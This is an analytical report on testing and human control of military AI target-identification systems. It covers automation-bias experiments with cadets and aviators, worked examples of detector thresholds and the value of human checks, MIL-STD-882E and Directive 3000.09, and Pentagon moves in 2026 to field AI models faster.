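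In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about half as often as the public did. The probabilities were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the aid, switching nearly twice as often when its source was well tested.

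The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because it may include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the paper says it analysed cases in which the two disagreed. The totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. For the public, there were 7,020 rounds, of which 45% had AI advice and half of those were easier, which gives about 1,580. If the totals do include every such round, many of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

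The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem and may even be understated. People can switch from a right answer to a wrong one only if they start with the right one, and the cadets probably did so more often than the public, since they got 77% right during practice compared with the public's 52%.

The reason the cadets were more resistant is less clear. They had military training and more background in AI, but they were also better at the task. They took the survey three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used AI. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of being the kind of person who attends West Point.

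*Leading the Convoy* also found that military participants perceived a simulated situation differently from civilian participants and made different decisions on the same information. Results from students are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a trained crew will accept a wrong label.

Experiments with service members are fewer and smaller. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid. The aid was correct either 100% or 60% of the time, and goggles dimmed the soldiers' view to varying degrees. Both the aid's reliability and the dimming had significant effects. This suggests that an unreliable aid affects trained soldiers with real weapons too, but 12 people are too few to give a useful error rate.

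*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They used the automation about equally at both levels, and their reported trust in it did not predict how much they used it. Each trial lasted about five minutes, which may have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

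The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was high. This was not an identification task, and handing over work when busy can be sensible. But if watchstanders also accept automated labels more readily when busy, they will check them least during an attack, when a mistaken identification is most likely to lead to a shot.

The direction of these findings probably applies to ships better than the percentages do. Trained crews are unlikely to be able to sense an aid's reliability without information or feedback, because the difficulty is statistical. They could show automation bias less often than the cadets because they know their equipment, or more often because a superior or a training programme has taught them to trust it, as Hawley says the Army taught its Patriot crews.

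The survey experiments also differ from work in a combat information center in ways that probably make people look more careful. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a watchstander usually sees the label first. About half of the advice was wrong, so nobody had to stay alert through hundreds of correct outputs. Because everyone received either advice or a notice that none was available, the experiments could not measure errors of omission, such as a crew relaxing because the screen shows no threat.

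### Tuning the detector and the person together

A detector and the watchstander who checks its alarms form a single system. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed such pairs with signal detection theory, the mathematics behind the response bias that Wang and colleagues measured. Sorkin and Woods showed that the alarm threshold that works best for the detector alone is generally not the best one for the pair, because the person's decisions depend on how often alarms are false and how much work they create.

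In the example of the ship with 1,000 tracks, five of them hostile, the system flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones at the sensitive setting, and 80% and 0.2% at the strict setting. Suppose the watchstander also has separate evidence about each alarm, such as a camera image. On that evidence, hostile and harmless objects differ on average by 1.5 standard deviations, with a normal distribution in each group. The watchstander considers both kinds of error equally bad and so follows the rifle user's rule, with p now the predictive value of an alarm.

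| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged, out of 5 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| False alarms | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Predictive value of an alarm | 19% | 67% |
| Evidence needed to confirm an alarm (k) | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Real alarms confirmed | 42% | 89% |
| Hostile tracks confirmed, out of 5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Harmless tracks confirmed as hostile | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The sensitive detector finds more attackers, but the watchstander using it confirms far fewer, despite being equally skilled in both columns. When four alarms in five are false, a sensible person needs strong evidence before believing one, and many real attackers do not produce evidence that strong. Frequent false alarms therefore make people less likely to respond to true ones, even if nobody is careless or tired.

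A heavier workload makes this worse. With 25 alarms to check, the watchstander may have so little time for each that the evidence separates the two kinds of object by only 0.75 standard deviations. The same rule would then confirm 6% of real alarms. An engineer who chose the sensitive setting, expecting people to reject the false alarms, would have made the ship less safe.

The strict setting is not always better, however. Suppose the watchstander considers a missed attacker 25 times as bad as a false confirmation and has time to check every alarm. The pair then confirms 93% of hostile tracks at the sensitive setting and 80% at the strict one, because the watchstander cannot check an attacker that the detector never flagged. But the pair also confirms about 13 harmless tracks as hostile at the sensitive setting, compared with 2 at the strict one. Designers therefore need to know how the crew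 will respond to alarms before they set the threshold, and to reconsider it if the crew's orders or workload change.

False alarms can also make people trust a detector less when it is silent. In later laboratory studies, false alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to relax when there was none, while misses affected only their willingness to relax. Logically, false alarms should not reduce trust in the detector's silence, since a detector that raises too many alarms may miss almost nothing. People seem to judge the aid as a whole, so a crew annoyed by false alarms may spend time searching for threats the detector would have caught.

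### What a check is worth

Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are wrong. One checker catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs. A second checker looks only at the data that produced the output, and so catches 20% of the errors while also rejecting 5% of the correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| | No check | Independent check | Check of the same data |
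|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and accepted | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Right but rejected | 0 | 45 (4.5%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 10% | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both systems nominally have a person who verifies every output. The independent check removes 80 errors but also rejects 45 good outputs. The check of the same data also rejects 45 good outputs but removes only 20 errors, so it rejects more good outputs than bad ones.

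A further check of the same data adds little. If 10% of outputs are wrong, and two people check independently and each catch 80% of the errors that reach them, they accept 0.4% of outputs in error. If the second person sees only what the first saw and catches 20% of the remaining errors, the figure is 1.6%, and the second person also rejects more correct outputs. The number of people who approve a target is therefore a poor measure of how well they checked it.

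Where an error arose determines whether a check is independent of it. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct four drones against air defences from an F-16 simulator. A tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each suspected target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The scores were misleading in some missions. Participants could check the combined score against the readings of individual drones.

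Such a check can reveal a mistake in combining the readings, but not a decoy that has fooled every sensor in the same way, because each reading would contain the same error. To detect the decoy, the pilot would need another source, such as an observer on the ground.

A check is worth its delay if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its wrong rejections and of the time it takes:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × r × R + T

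- e is the error rate of the outputs.
- c is the catch rate, the share of errors that the checker finds.
- H is the harm avoided when the checker catches an error.
- r is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects.
- R is the cost of rejecting a correct output.
- T is the cost of the time that each check takes, including any danger from waiting.

Solving for e gives the error rate above which checking pays:

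e = (r × R + T) ÷ (c × H + r × R)

Suppose a wrong output does 100 units of harm, a wrong rejection does 20, and the time each check takes counts as 1. The independent checker then reduces total harm if more than 2.5% of outputs are wrong. For the checker who sees only the same data as the system, the threshold is 9.5%, so that check is barely worth doing at the example's 10% error rate.

The harm from delays and mistakes differs greatly between cases. For a building on a list of planned targets, a short delay usually does little harm, and a mistake can kill everyone inside. If a mistaken strike does 10,000 times as much harm as the check, and wrongly rejecting a target does almost none, a check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile even if only one target in 8,000 is wrong. The twenty-second checks that officers described for Lavender saved time, but the delay from a longer check would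 probably have done little harm compared with a mistaken strike.

Missile defence is the hard case because rejecting a real missile can kill more people than shooting down a friendly aircraft. If a wrong rejection is ten times as harmful as a wrong engagement, and delay does no harm, the independent check is worthwhile only when more than 38% of the missile labels are wrong. In the illustrative count for Patriot in 2003, with 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 96% of the labels were wrong, so checking was clearly worthwhile for any crew that had time to do it. When a missile is seconds from impact, T becomes so large that no check is worth the wait, and the only way to prevent errors is to improve the identification beforehand.

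The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the experiments suggest it falls as the automation improves. Suppose new software cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%, and the checkers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of outputs that are wrong and accepted falls only from 2% to 1.5%. With the costs in the first example, the check is no longer worth doing, although it would be if the checkers still caught 80% of errors.

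Commanders can measure the catch rate by inserting known errors into exercises, such as a friendly track with a hostile label, and counting how many the crew finds. If a crew catches 80 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The inserted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a crew that catches mislabelled aircraft in an exercise may still miss a stale IFF reply.

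## How the US military sets the required testing and human control

Two Pentagon documents govern most of the testing and human control of automated weapons. MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard, determines how thoroughly a programme must analyse and test its software. Directive 3000.09 determines what control people must have over a weapon. Neither sets a maximum rate of misses or false alarms.

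### Control and severity in MIL-STD-882E

For hardware, engineers rate a risk by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. For software, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text of MIL-STD-882E, replaces likelihood with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment. It does so because engineers cannot estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they can for a machine part.

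The analyst first rates the worst possible outcome, which is "catastrophic" if it includes a death or a loss of $10 million or more. The analyst then puts the software into one of five control categories. A matrix combines the two ratings into a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the minimum work required. The table shows the results when someone could die.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required analysis, besides in-depth safety testing |
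|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
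| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on the information to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | None of these | 5 | None, and no safety testing |

The required work shrinks as the possible harm does. For "influential" software that could at worst cause an injury and a few lost workdays, the index is 4, which requires safety testing but no analysis.

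If a programme leaves tasks for index 1 incomplete, the programme manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

The index therefore reflects how hard engineers looked for faults and does not measure how often the software is wrong. A classifier could pass every task for index 1 and still raise false alarms on 2% of airliners, if its specification allowed that rate.

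The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended version called Change 1. A 2024 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, links the amendment to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. It also describes a working group that was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or refer to civilian standards instead.

### The same software as adviser and as shooter

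Suppose a program on a destroyer labels tracks as probably friendly or probably hostile, and the crew decides what to do. Its developers would probably classify it as "influential", which gives index 3. They would have to analyse what the program should count as hostile and which data reach it, and test it in depth, but nobody would have to review the detailed design or the code.

A stricter analyst could count a label used in a decision to fire as critical information. The program would then be "redundant fault tolerant", with index 2, but only if the crew had several independent safeguards. On USS Gettysburg, several checks reportedly passed through one faulty program, so the cruiser's identification software might not have qualified even for that category.

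If the same program instead fires unless someone stops it, as Patriot did in automatic mode, the index rises to 1. The software is "semi-autonomous" if the crew has enough time to intervene and "autonomous" if it doesn't. Both categories lead to index 1 when someone could die, so the required testing is the same even if engineers disagree about which category applies.

The extra work required at index 1 suits ordinary software better than learned classifiers. A learned model can confuse airliners with missiles because of the numbers set in training, even when the code that runs it is short and correct. Reviewers would probably find more errors by examining the training data than by reading the code.

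MIL-STD-882E also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. The best is to remove it by design, followed by changing the design to make the hazard less likely or less severe, adding safety devices, and adding warnings. Procedures and training rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for hazards that could kill. An instruction to check every label is a procedure, so this ranking makes it a weak remedy for a classifier that mislabels airliners.

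### When advice amounts to control

The standard already classifies some advisory software as "semi-autonomous", even though a person presses the button. This applies when the software displays an instruction to act immediately and a fault or delay in the software could allow an accident.

The category's wording on time is confusing. It covers urgent displays where "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Literally, this describes an operator who has barely enough time or too little, but the drafters may have meant the opposite. If they did, advice that comes too late for anyone to respond fits "autonomous" better. When lives are at stake, the index is 1 either way.

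Human control is harder to ensure when an operator may ignore the software's label but has no time to check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and no data link. They made the decision to fire, but had little besides the software's label to base it on.

One way to settle such cases would be to measure how many of the software's errors get past the operator. Suppose operators have time for an independent check on 30% of alarms, catch 80% of the errors among those, and catch none of the others. The share of errors that gets through is:

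1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76%

If a crew usually fails to catch the software's errors, the software has much of the practical effect of control, even if it is officially classed as advisory. A reasonable rule would be to treat advisory software as control software when more than half of its errors get past trained operators in realistic exercises. The exact threshold would be arbitrary, but a programme could measure its software against it.

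The main objection to such a rule is its cost, since it might move much of a warship's air-defence software to index 1. But a programme could avoid the extra work by giving operators an earlier warning or a separate source of information, either of which would also make the ship safer.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version of the directive appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. No updated text seems to have been made public since then.

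Under the 2023 version of the directive, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a ship can defend itself automatically against a salvo of missiles. It also does not define "appropriate", so testers have no set level of human judgment to test against.

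The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator input, and it is "operator-supervised" if a person can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates these semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories with the common terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", respectively.

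Unlike the directive, MIL-STD-882E defines software as "semi-autonomous" if it acts on its own but leaves time to intervene. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could therefore be semi-autonomous under the standard but autonomous under the directive.

The directive is more specific about testing, and requires developmental and operational tests of all the weapons it covers in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or request more operator input. Displays must give "transparent feedback on system status". Gettysburg's IFF display would have failed that requirement because it made old replies look current.

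Testing also continues after a weapon is deployed. Changes to the system require tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. One example is the move of Patriot's automatic mode into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot appear to fit this description. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons and those granted a waiver must still meet the testing requirements.

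### Software that only produces intelligence

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a mine-hunting drone such as Knifefish or software that only produces intelligence.

But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to identify targets, rank them or point them out to operators. The same image-recognition model is therefore covered when it is part of a ship's combat system but not when it fills an intelligence database, even if planners later send a missile to coordinates from that database.

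Maven is a borderline case because its users can analyse intelligence, choose a weapon and order a strike on one platform. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then clearly fall under the directive, which requires that staff be able to audit a weapon's data sources. At Minab, such an audit could have caught the outdated record.

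The White House memorandum requires testing for all national security AI, including intelligence software that the directive doesn't cover, but leaves the methods to later guidance.

The boundary of what counts as an autonomous weapon may soon matter more, because in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. If the AI selected a target and initiated an attack on it, the system would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive and would need senior approval unless an exemption applied. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future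 systems.

In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could not drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, but the law would be as vague as the directive about what counts as appropriate.

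### Testing a model that keeps changing

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives government test teams non-binding advice. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It therefore recommends that testers join a project early, evaluate the training data as well as the model and the finished system, and continue testing after fielding.

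The guidebook shows a classifier's errors in a confusion matrix, which counts how often objects of each true type received each label. Its advantage over a single accuracy figure is clearest when a model changes. Suppose testers run two versions of a model on the same 800 airliners and 200 attack drones.

| Error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner labelled hostile | 10 | 40 |
| Airliner labelled friendly military | 30 | 5 |
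| Drone labelled airliner | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Both versions are 95% accurate, but the new one misses half as many drones and misidentifies four times as many airliners as hostile. A crew that had learned how far to trust the old version would need to learn how far to trust the new one.

The guidebook calls this "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. It recommends testing for it during development, while the design is still cheap to change. Testers could vary the system's reliability between exercises and check whether the crew's reliance changes with it. The Army aviators who used automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability would have failed such a test.

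The guidebook also treats rapid changes to a system as an obstacle to testing, and its answer is to test continuously. Running old and new versions on the same recorded tracks makes this cheaper, because people need to examine only the tracks on which the versions disagree. Suppose every track is either hostile or harmless, so that one version must be right in each disagreement. If the new version is wrong in 15 of 20 disagreements, the probability of a result at least that bad from two equally good versions is:

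(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2^20 ≈ 2%

The numbers in brackets count the ways the new version could be wrong 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 times. The result is good evidence that the update made the software worse. But the method cannot reveal errors that both versions make, or problems in conditions nobody has recorded.

This edition of the guidebook leaves generative AI to future releases, so it offers little specific guidance on the language models that the Pentagon has since decided to field fastest.

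### Results that arrive after the ships

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that crews of new warships often get test results too late to be of much use. Delays in building the first ship of a class push back its operational tests, so sailors may first learn what the ship can and cannot do during training, fleet exercises or its first deployments.

The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford began its initial operational tests in August 2022, and its deployments may extend them into fiscal year 2027. The Navy also expects to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines under contract before it finishes the initial tests of the first one. By then, fixing a serious design fault would be expensive.

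The auditors also found that Navy policy does not guarantee the fleet consistent representation on the teams that plan the tests. This affects how useful the results are, because a programme office may want to know whether a radar meets its specified range, while a watch officer needs to know how often it loses an aircraft during a helicopter landing. GAO recommended consistent representation, but the Navy did not agree.

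The Navy's self-defence test ship, a remotely controlled old destroyer, lets it test a ship's defences against missiles at close range with nobody aboard. The results also show whether the Navy's simulations are realistic. Without the test ship, testers would have less evidence that a low error rate in simulation holds at sea. The Navy agreed in part with a recommendation about the ship, and it has no clear plan for replacing it.

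The Navy did accept the third recommendation, for a coordinated plan to invest in digital test tools. Each shipbuilding programme largely pays for its own tools, which discourages investment in tools that several programmes could use. One such tool would be a shared library of recorded tracks, which would make frequent software updates much easier to check.

GAO studied whole ships, and software usually changes much faster. But if the Navy can't get a ship's test results to its crew before deployment, it will find it even harder to do this for a model that changes every few months.

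### Thirty days to field a new model

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy to speed up its adoption of AI. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, the strategy calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements, except those set by law. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own rules, so the board could presumably waive parts of them, but it could not waive operational tests that the law requires.

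Soldiers can also die while a system awaits approval, which is the argument for moving faster. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. In March, a drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait, and similar deaths could follow if a better detector is ready but still awaiting paperwork.

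Whether more testing saves lives depends on the numbers. It does if:

q × s × H > m × v

- q is the chance that the system has a fatal fault nobody has found.
- s is the chance that the extra tests would find it.
- H is the number of deaths the fault would cause.
- m is the delay in months.
- v is the number of lives the system would save each month.

Suppose a new air-defence program would save one life every two months, and testing would delay its use by three months. The delay would lead to 1.5 more deaths on average. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would bring down an airliner carrying 290 people, and the tests have a 60% chance of finding it, testing would prevent 1.74 deaths on average, so testing first would be slightly better. In a heavier war, where the program would save five lives a month, the delay would lead to 15 more deaths, and fielding the program immediately would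 be better.

The argument for speed is weakest in its estimate of v, because nobody knows how many lives a detector will save until tests show how many drones it finds. An untested detector might save none. Hegseth's memo partly addresses this by allowing interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Deciding when a change is "material" is harder, because a retrained model can look almost identical to the old one but make different errors.

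A 30-day limit also suits some tests much better than others. A computer can run a new model on thousands of recorded cases overnight, but a crew at sea facing ten independent trial attacks a day would need all 30 days to complete the 299 error-free trials that show an error rate below 1%, even without weather delays.

The essay supports removing unnecessary barriers but argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff and equipment to evaluate the systems it fields. In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then also lost staff. Meanwhile, the number of companies authorised to supply leading AI models for the most secret networks rose from one to eight. The essay says the department relies on the vendors' own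 benchmarks, and that vendors have an obvious interest in good scores.

It also argues that haste can be counterproductive, since operators will avoid a tool if nobody has mapped its failure modes. This is plausible, though the experiments on human checking suggest that people may also trust a new aid too much at first. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and missed it, which gives the critics some support.

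The essay attributes a one-month deployment rule to the June memorandum as well, but the memorandum contains no such rule. Under the memorandum, agencies must make advanced models available "without delay", and the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence have 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It does not name an office to test each new model, so the essay's complaint about capacity is still valid.

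Critics have also questioned whether people can approve targets fast enough. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to War on the Rocks. If a cell of 20 people, the size the Army tried in its exercises, shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, but probably too short to compare a target record with new images and public sources.

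### Iris, a track filter for two warships

The rules would apply to Iris, a naval prototype made by Rebellion Defense that filters a ship's sensor data for potential targets and predicts what they will do. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reports that the Navy extended the company's contract by 14 months and that two warships were to test the software in 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that these tests have taken place, and neither the company nor the Navy seems to have published an error rate.

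Iris flags contacts whose behaviour does not match their stated identity. The company's chief executive, Ben FitzGerald, gave the examples of a small, slow aircraft that identifies itself as an airliner and an oil tanker moving faster than any tanker is known to travel. Iris also flags ships travelling close to their own top speed, which requires correct records of each ship's top speed. An outdated record would cause false alarms or misses even if the software worked perfectly.

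Under MIL-STD-882E, the right category depends on which function the Navy uses:

| Use of Iris | Probable category | Index if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights odd contacts and leaves all others visible | Influential | 3 |
| Proposes a weapon for a target, and a person with independent information approves it | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 |
| Hides contacts it considers irrelevant, during an attack that needs an immediate response | Semi-autonomous | 1 |

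Hiding contacts leaves the crew with nothing to check, even though it sounds like the most modest of these uses. The standard also calls for engineers to re-evaluate older software functions when those functions become part of a larger combination of systems. The company is designing Iris to work with Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System, so the Navy would need to test those combinations as well as Iris itself.

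Although Iris carries no weapon, Directive 3000.09 would probably cover it as part of a ship's combat system because it helps identify targets and assign weapons to them. Iris would not need senior approval as long as an operator selects each target. If its labels fed an automatic firing mode, the ship would be operating an autonomous weapon. The exemption for ship defence might still remove the need for senior review, but testing would be required.

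A trial on two ships could measure the false alarm rate precisely. If each ship tracked 500 harmless contacts a day for 30 days, the Navy would have 30,000 cases. If the contacts were independent and the false alarm rate were 2%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.16 percentage points.

Testers would learn much less about misses from the same trial, because real attackers are rare and a few dozen target drones would not be enough to establish a low miss rate.
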